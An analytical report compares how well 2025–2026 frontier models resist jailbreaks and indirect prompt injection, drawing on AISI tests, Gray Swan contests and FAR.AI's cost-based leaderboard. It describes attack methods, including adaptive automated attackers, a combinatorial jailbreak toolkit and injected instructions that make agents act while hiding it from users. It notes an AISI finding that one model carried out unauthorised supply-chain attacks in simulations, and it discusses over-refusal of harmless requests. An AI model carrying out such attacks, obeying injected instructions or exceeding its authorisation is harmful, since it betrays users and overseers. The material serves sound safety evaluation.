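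GPT-5.6 may have been harder to break than the unnamed system that took seven hours in 2025, even though AISI broke GPT-5.6 "within hours". The two tests covered different subjects, and the testers' access and experience may have differed too. But the results show that AISI could still succeed despite better monitors.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its strongest claim about robustness when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a post about its preparations, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It attributed the improvement to new training techniques for robustness, whereas in earlier cards it had emphasised reasoning about policy. This explanation is closer to Davies's account, although Astra is also a reasoning model and OpenAI still says that reasoning helps its models resist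 jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a static test that favours the new model. OpenAI had attacking models write jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly. If the 91.5% and 59% come from this test, the gap overstates the improvement, much as attacks written for o3-mini had made o3-mini look weak. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, so the results depend less on the model's familiarity with the attacks.

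A second test in the card is closer to AISI's question. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. Given a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it resists all *n*. This is much harder than scoring well on average, because even a small chance of a successful attack adds up over repeated attempts. OpenAI reported that Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, against attackers quite unlike those used in training.

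OpenAI then tested the model together with its safeguards. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits, and OpenAI introduced measures against them. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system, knowing which stage had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

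That is a better result than GPT-5's, and the testers had more information than an ordinary attacker. But the criteria for a jailbreak were demanding. It had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the testers then measured how much of the model's hacking ability survived. In its account of this work, OpenAI doesn't name the four organisations or say how many hours they spent, so readers can't judge how hard the testers tried. Readers also can't tell whether the same testers would have broken GPT-5.6, so they don't know whether Astra was the harder target.

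Astra also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests about biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded system allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%. The rise in correct refusals is much larger in percentage points than the rise in mistaken ones, though biologists with legitimate questions would notice the extra refusals.

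### Who published the government results

The public record of AISI's work on OpenAI's models has become fuller since 2024, but its most useful details rarely appear together.

| Model | What became public about AISI's tests | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | That AISI had tested a version of the model, without results | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Several model-level jailbreaks and one complete bypass, without times | OpenAI |
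| Unnamed systems, December 2025 | Times from 10 minutes to over seven hours | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for all the cyber queries supplied | AISI and OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours | OpenAI |

OpenAI left the UK and US institutes' results out of the o1 card, but for GPT-5 it summarised AISI's findings in a few sentences. The US institute, by then called CAISI, had also tested the safeguards, but OpenAI's account of the government tests includes none of CAISI's findings.

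OpenAI wrote these summaries, so it chose which findings and explanations to include. It still disclosed a complete bypass on launch day, which a company concerned only with appearances would hardly have done. But without the number of hours, outsiders could not compare GPT-5 with earlier or later models.

AISI explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. When it published expert times in December 2025, it withheld the models' names and said that the report was not meant to compare particular models or developers. The results published under GPT-5's name did not include a time.

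AISI itself published a jailbreak result for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card for the model gave the institute's safeguard tests their own section. An AISI evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, released on 28 September 2026, found that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding concerns what the model does on its own initiative, not whether users can jailbreak it. No outside jailbreak test of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared to be public by early December 2026.

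## Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 in the prompt-injection contests of 2025 and 2026

AISI attacked GPT-5 as a malicious user would, trying to get forbidden help with biology. Late in 2025, Gray Swan began a series of contests on a different threat, indirect prompt injection. Some of the same tricks work for both jailbreaks and injections, but an injection harms the user or the agent's operator, not the public. The contests are therefore only weak evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks.

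The first contest included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which their developers had already tested for prompt injection. The results supported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.5 was its most robust model, but Opus 4.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far smaller than in Anthropic's own tests.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports tests on several kinds of task. The tests of coding and computer use (operating a graphical interface) used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that keeps revising its attacks. These are Shade's success rates without safeguards outside the model.

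| Model and task | Thinking | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | On | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | Off | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | On | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | Off | 29.9% | 87.5% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | On | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | Off | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use | On | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use | Off | 28.4% | 85.7% |

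Thinking lowered the single-attempt rate by 40% or more in all four comparisons. The rates for 200 attempts are less precise because they count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. They are consistent with the totals in a later Anthropic card, 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic's safeguards for computer use reduced Opus 4.5's rate with thinking off from 28.6% to 14.3%, or from four scenarios to two. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 92.9% with the safeguards on, an increase of only one scenario. A model with a perfect score on 14 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of up to about 19%.

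The perfect score also depended on the attacker. Anthropic wrote that it would develop stronger attacks for computer use. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that attacks on computer-use tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, with thinking on and no safeguards. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation for these rates than a much weaker model, particularly since Opus 4.6 withstood all the coding attacks.

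Gray Swan also tested Opus 4.5 on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, built from the spring 2025 contest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Extra attempts helped attackers less than that, evidently because the model was more vulnerable on some targets than on others. Rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had rates of up to 92%.

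### OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5 family

OpenAI's early GPT-5 system cards give much less detail. For GPT-5, OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injections in web browsing, tool output and coding. It described each test in one sentence and didn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore injected instructions and added a safeguard outside the model. Once GPT-5 has read from a connector, such as a link to the user's email, it can open only saved copies of web pages, so an injected instruction can't make it send private data out through a live request.

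OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.2 card that high scores on its tests were weak evidence because the tests did not measure resistance to new attacks. They used known attacks on email connectors and function calls, and came from the same data as the model's training examples. VentureBeat reports a single robustness score for GPT-5.5 against known connector attacks, 0.963, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4. The failure rate therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold.

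OpenAI published more results for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI has also used GPT-Red to make its models more robust (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). Practice against the same attacker may therefore explain part of Sol's low failure rate. Indirect attacks succeeded more often. Their average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the smaller versions, Terra and Luna.

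### Gray Swan's part in both kinds of evidence

Much of Anthropic's evidence on prompt injection is only partly independent. For the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Gray Swan selected attacks devised by contest participants and ran the test itself, which makes the figures more credible than those from a private test. But Anthropic decided which results to publish and how to present them, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform.

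Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that each laboratory gets the contest attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to train its defences. Gray Swan withholds the rest from the laboratories so that the benchmark stays useful, but gives the full set to the UK and US institutes, which can run the complete benchmark themselves. As after the spring 2025 contest, later high scores may partly reflect training on the attacks that laboratories received.

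Shade also has a bias. Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, commissioned a Shade test of its first model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that comparisons between developers call for caution because Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models. Such an attacker should be unusually good at breaking Claude.

### The contest published in March 2026

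*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first contest, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. The results come from the two main waves, which had 37 target behaviours, and exclude a pilot wave that had four. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one scenario, an assistant encountered a hidden instruction to mark an urgent email as read.

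In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response hid this from the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model graded the response. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. However, participants had only one turn to influence the agent. The organisers asked developers to switch off filters around the models, so the results mainly reflect the robustness of the models themselves.

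Each attempt counted as a chat. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The overall success rate was 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues published the per-chat rates.

| Model | Developer | Thinking | Success per chat |
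|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Off | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Off | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | On | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | On | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | On | 8.5% |

These are five of the 13 models, including the most and least robust. The other eight came from OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, like the Claude models, had notably low attack success rates. According to the paper, the more robust models, including GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of chats, and in 24% to 46% of those chats the response also passed its test. Attacks on GPT-5 therefore succeeded in at most about 1.4% of chats.

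Participants' attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 behaviours and against Gemini 2.5 Pro on all of them. As in the spring 2025 contest, a model's developer mattered more to its robustness than its general capability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attack success rates against them were very different.

The design was fairer than the earlier contest's in one respect, the order in which participants saw the models. The platform gave every model a random code name for each participant and sorted the list by code name, so the first model listed differed from person to person. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. But people could still concentrate on particular models, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. One person supplied 63 nearly identical successful attacks across nine models, so the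 successes are far from independent.

Anthropic also proposed the contest and helped with its design and the paper. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios too. Anthropic's influence could affect a close ranking, but it would hardly explain a 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when attackers didn't know which model they faced.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, and the results support the ranking. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

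The contest showed a smaller improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 than Anthropic's card did. In the card, with thinking off, Shade's single-attempt success rate in coding was about 43 times as high for Sonnet as for Opus. In the contest, the success rate was twice as high for Sonnet, and part of that difference came from the requirement to hide the attack. Once the agent had carried out the harmful action, its response met this requirement 37.1% of the time for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the contest success rates by these figures suggests that Sonnet took the harmful action in about 2.7% of chats and Opus in about 2.1%.

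One possible reason is that participants saved better attacks for Opus once they found it difficult. Another is that Shade had learned mainly from older models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic says the coding attacker trained on a previous set of models before attacking the new ones. If the same was true in 2025, the test favoured Opus 4.5, just as attacks written for an older GPT model favour its successor.

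### What the contest could not show about reasoning

The organisers disabled thinking on ten of the 13 models so that models without a thinking mode could compete on equal terms. The contest can therefore rank those products, but it can't show how reasoning affected their robustness. The other three models don't show this either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did worst with thinking on, but nobody attacked it with thinking off.

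The closest thing to a test of reasoning's effect was a replay of attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. Attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the thinking version and 35% against the other. With 2,449 attacks on each, that gap is more than three standard errors, if the attacks were independent. Participants had originally found 211 of the attacks using the thinking version, which made the comparison slightly unfair to it. But Moonshot released the two as separate models, so they may differ in more than reasoning.

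A proper test would enter the same model twice, with thinking on and off, and assign participants to the two versions at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, each version would need about

*n* = 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

chats, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. If thinking cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, about 4,700 chats per version would be enough. Detecting a smaller fall, from 1% to 0.8%, would take about 35,000. Opus 4.5 received 12,000 chats in the contest, so a test of this kind could have found a large effect but would probably have missed a modest one. Since chats by the same person aren't independent, the real numbers would be higher. Gray Swan would also need to replay the attacks found on each version against the other, because in spring 2025 attacks found with Claude's thinking off had transferred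 poorly to the version with it on.

Anthropic's cards include similar comparisons with Shade as the attacker. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards. The attacker was probably stronger in 2026, so rows from different years are not comparable.

| Model | Card | Coding, thinking on | Coding, thinking off | Computer use, thinking on | Computer use, thinking off |
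|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 17.7% | 29.9% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2026 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 0.54% | 0.39% |

Thinking helped a good deal in six of the ten comparisons. In the other four, attacks succeeded slightly more often with thinking on, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In coding, the models that gained nothing from thinking, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, already resisted almost every attack without it. This pattern fits the idea that reasoning can make up for gaps in a model's training and helps less once training has closed them.

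Few outside tests compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Cisco reports that enabling reasoning on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate by almost 45 percentage points in otherwise identical tests. But in those tests a user attacked the model over several turns, so the result is evidence about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

### Later rounds and the developers' cards

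Dziemian and colleagues planned to test models with and without thinking in the next contest. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The report lists the UK and US institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

Contest results appear in system cards mainly as benchmarks built from the attacks. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored close to the best possible result for several releases. It now uses 1,130 attacks from the first-quarter round, chosen because they worked on several models. That round had 28 new scenarios, with attacker goals such as stealing private data or causing unintended payments. The Opus 5 system card gives these success rates for an attacker with 15 attempts.

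| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

All the models used thinking, so this comparison can't isolate its effect either. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some. If anything, this favoured its rivals. But Anthropic may have benefited from helping to develop the series and from training on attacks it received after earlier rounds.

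The results for GPT-5.6 partly agree with OpenAI's own. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's average of 3.77%. But Luna, the most robust of the three versions in OpenAI's tests, was the least robust by a wide margin against Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's figures are averages over its own tests, so the choice of attacks probably explains the reversal.

It is hard to tell from the contests alone whether models became more robust, because each round brings new scenarios and new models, and regular participants gain experience. Gray Swan could solve this by entering the same older model in every round for reference. For now, replays of fixed attacks are more informative. Attacks from the first contest worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had originally used 344 of the 2,679 attacks successfully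 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could inflate its rate, but even if all 344 worked again, its rate on the rest would be about 37%.

Among other developers, Anthropic cut the attack success rate over 15 attempts by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while the rate for OpenAI's flagship hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that by autumn 2026, attacks from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But their own automated attackers succeeded against every model they tested, including Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios.

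Some of Anthropic's earlier cards also reported live bug bounties, in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when Anthropic published that model's card. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a challenge with leading AI laboratories and a $300,000 prize pool, its largest. This is probably the three-week bounty on indirect prompt injection that the *Beam Model Technical Report* described in November as under way, sponsored by Reflection and other laboratories.

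That bounty targets production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent and manages its tools. Participants therefore have to get past any filters and permissions built into the product, as well as the model's training. The results should be closer to the risk that users face than those of the first contest, where the organisers had asked for filters to be off, but for the same reason they will be harder to compare with the earlier rounds.

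## Four models of 2026 compared by the cost of breaking them

On 29 July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI, one of the outside groups that had tested GPT-5's safeguards, published its AI Security Leaderboard. It ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, whereas the prompt-injection contests ranked them by how often attacks succeeded. The leaderboard covers four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI, now part of SpaceX. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It found many for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, at an average cost of less than $300 each. All four models reason before answering, so whether a model reasons cannot explain the difference.

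### How FAR.AI tested the models

*AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

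The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half openly stated a harmful purpose, and half were for technical information with little legitimate use. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, then ran those that passed on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as universal for that model and domain.

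This was a static test. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, though they acknowledged that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a response had to pass on all three. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the autograder had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The 75% bar was therefore stricter than it looks. At these error rates, an attack that works 90% of the time would score only about 69% and wouldn't count.

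In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked might score only 67%. It is therefore less certain that a model with no recorded universal jailbreak in biology resisted them all. But ten attacks on Grok 4.3, an earlier model, did reach the threshold for a universal jailbreak in biology, so the grader's miss rate evidently varied.

The graders did not check whether the answers were correct. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, discussed this problem in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* One research group had found that jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while Anthropic researchers had found almost no loss in newer models.

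### How the cost is calculated

FAR.AI calculated its best-known figures by dividing what it had spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 18 at an average of $278 each, or about $5,000 in total.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten slight variations on the same idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who tries candidates one at a time in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable. Slightly simplified, the formula is

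cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *r*

Here *c* is the average price of an attempt. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests, and *s* is the average chance that it succeeds on at least half. Candidates that do so get a longer test of 103 attempts in total, the smallest number that reliably distinguishes a 75% success rate from 85%. The part in square brackets is the expected number of attempts per candidate. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker expects to try *N* / *W* candidates for each one that passes both. The factor *r* is at least 1 and raises the cost if the successful candidates resemble each other.

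Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests and none are near-duplicates. The expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44.

If no candidate works, *W* is zero and the cost is infinite, so the researchers set *W* to about 3, the highest expected number of successes compatible, at the 95% level, with finding none. This gives a minimum cost of $14,200. The minimum is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in biology, so it evidently reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model. The two leaders could differ greatly in robustness without the leaderboard showing it.

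The calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and pays only for using the model. It leaves out the cost of labour and of accounts that a developer might ban, although Gleave considers bans a weak defence because people can buy replacement accounts from resellers. The cost also depends on what the developer charges and how much text the model produces, so a model that is more expensive to use or writes longer chains of thought would look more robust even if it were no harder to jailbreak.

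### Results by model and domain

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost with random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

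The gap is clearest in the 500 expert attacks, of which 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the attacks were independent, the true rate for a model that withstood all 500 is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would probably have broken Grok 4.5 within a few tries, so $58 is a generous estimate of its resistance to experts.

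The stricter cost estimates vary by domain.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sometimes claims more than these results support. It presents $58 as the price of an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the researchers found no universal biology jailbreak for that model. It also says both weak models "broke for under $300", which is true only by the simple average, because the stricter estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro are all above $300.

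The post also describes cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the stricter estimate, however, cyber is the most expensive to jailbreak of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar to each other or only just reached the 75% threshold.

The claimed difference of more than a hundredfold also mixes two methods, because $58 is a simple average and the $14,200 minimum comes from the stricter formula. When the stricter formula is used for both, the minimum is 69 to 139 times the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its four weak domains, and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real gaps may be larger, because $14,200 is only a minimum for the two leading models.

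The ranking of the models is more reliable than the costs. If the attacker skipped the eight-request screen, the cost would rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also varied their other assumptions, and the ranking never changed.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says that finding no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards follows the same principle. It requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered universal jailbreak can reliably produce practical help in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, so a failure means that a developer has fallen behind its competitors. Passing is much less informative, since even $14,200 would be affordable for an organised criminal group,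 and Gleave thought a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models within weeks.

According to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI's red team tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, one of the winners. OpenAI may therefore have had more opportunity than its rivals to fix the kinds of weaknesses FAR.AI looks for. That wouldn't explain why Claude Fable 5 did equally well, and another index gives some support to the ranking. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on the security company's own leaderboard.

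### What happened without a jailbreak

The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten responses was harmful. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro one each, and Grok 4.5 fifteen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally safe on plain requests, so a developer's ordinary refusal score would not have shown the difference between them that appeared under attack.

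The same exercise shows how often each company's service blocked a request before the model could write anything. This table averages those rates across the two sets of requests.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
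| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's filters stopped every plain request to Claude Fable 5, so its perfect score is good evidence about the product, but outsiders can learn little from it about the refusals trained into the model, including any that depend on reasoning. The jailbreaks may have got some requests past the filters, but the report doesn't give results by layer for requests with jailbreaks.

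For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, biology was the only domain in which the service blocked most requests, and the only one without a universal jailbreak. Grok 4.5's filter blocked 39% of chemistry requests when no attack was used, but some attacks still reached the 75% threshold. They could not have done so if the filter had kept blocking at that rate, so they must have evaded it at least some of the time.

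GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception to the pattern. OpenAI's service let through nearly all plain requests about chemical weapons and most of those about explosives and radiological and nuclear weapons, yet no attack was universal in those domains either. The model's trained refusals, or monitors that acted after it began responding, must have provided much of the protection.

Strict filters can also block harmless questions, and FAR.AI's test didn't include any harmless questions. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated this as a biology question and passed him to an older Claude model. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but a service can raise its price on the leaderboard by refusing more questions, without losing points for blocking harmless ones.

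### Comparison with the developers' claims

FAR.AI introduced its measure after all four models were released, so their system cards contain no comparable price. According to the launch post, developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure. Such comparisons can hide uneven progress. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found with expert attacks fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains.

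The evidence OpenAI has published on GPT-5.6 is less favorable than FAR.AI's result. AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks, but they knew a good deal about the safeguards. Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, but an attack that succeeded on the other 41% would still be well below FAR.AI's threshold. GPT-5.5, which AISI had also jailbroken, passed FAR.AI's test too.

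Anthropic said the findings reflected sustained investment in its safeguards. FAR.AI's test confirms that Claude Fable 5 withstands common attacks, but doesn't show that it can't be jailbroken. The difference mattered that summer because the US government had restricted access to the model over concerns about its cyber capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The software developer Simon Willison quoted an Axios report that one way to get the restrictions lifted was for Anthropic to make sure its models couldn't be jailbroken, though Axios added that perfect resistance may be impossible.

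Rohin Shah, who directs work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He also said that Google applies multiple layers of protection throughout development and deployment. FAR.AI's figures support the second claim for biology, where Google's service blocked nearly every plain request. They show little sign of a similar filter in the other domains, although filters that act on a model's output would not appear in the table.

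Shah's point about severity is partly fair, because FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But a jailbreak that draws detailed, relevant answers to three-quarters of the requests about chemical weapons is hard to dismiss as minor. Developers disagree about severity too. Gleave said one company might treat a universal jailbreak as its top priority, while another replied that fixing a similar one was not on its roadmap. A common scale may help, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

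xAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, but its later models may be more robust. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a more recent ranking, Grok 4.7 High is in third place with a score of 93.31, compared with 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. If xAI repaired the weaknesses this quickly, that would fit FAR.AI's view that known defences could have closed them. xAI might also have learned to resist the particular attacks in F5's index.

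Google and OpenAI have released newer models as well. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates per attempt can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced another new ranking, which combines refusals of harmful requests, including some under common jailbreaks, with answers to harmless ones, so a service that blocks too much would lose points.

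### What the results say about reasoning

FAR.AI ran all four models with reasoning switched on. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 used their highest reasoning setting throughout. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium setting in the first stage, where most attacks fail, and would have used a high one later. If a higher setting gave any advantage, it should have helped Gemini and Grok, the two models that failed.

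Timm and colleagues wrote that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, but they did not vary the reasoning setting to test this. The leaderboard therefore can't show how much reasoning contributed to any model's robustness. Grok 4.5 might have done even worse without it. The results do show that reasoning at a high setting is not enough to protect a model against common jailbreaks.

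The weak models failed even though they could recognise harm. The researchers asked each model to classify all 360 requests, without a jailbreak, and counted a refusal to classify as "harmful". Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every request harmful and Grok 4.5 all but one. OpenAI blamed ambiguous requests for failures in its 2025 study of reasoning effort. That explanation is much less convincing here, although expert reviewers thought some of the requests about chemistry and explosives could have legitimate uses.

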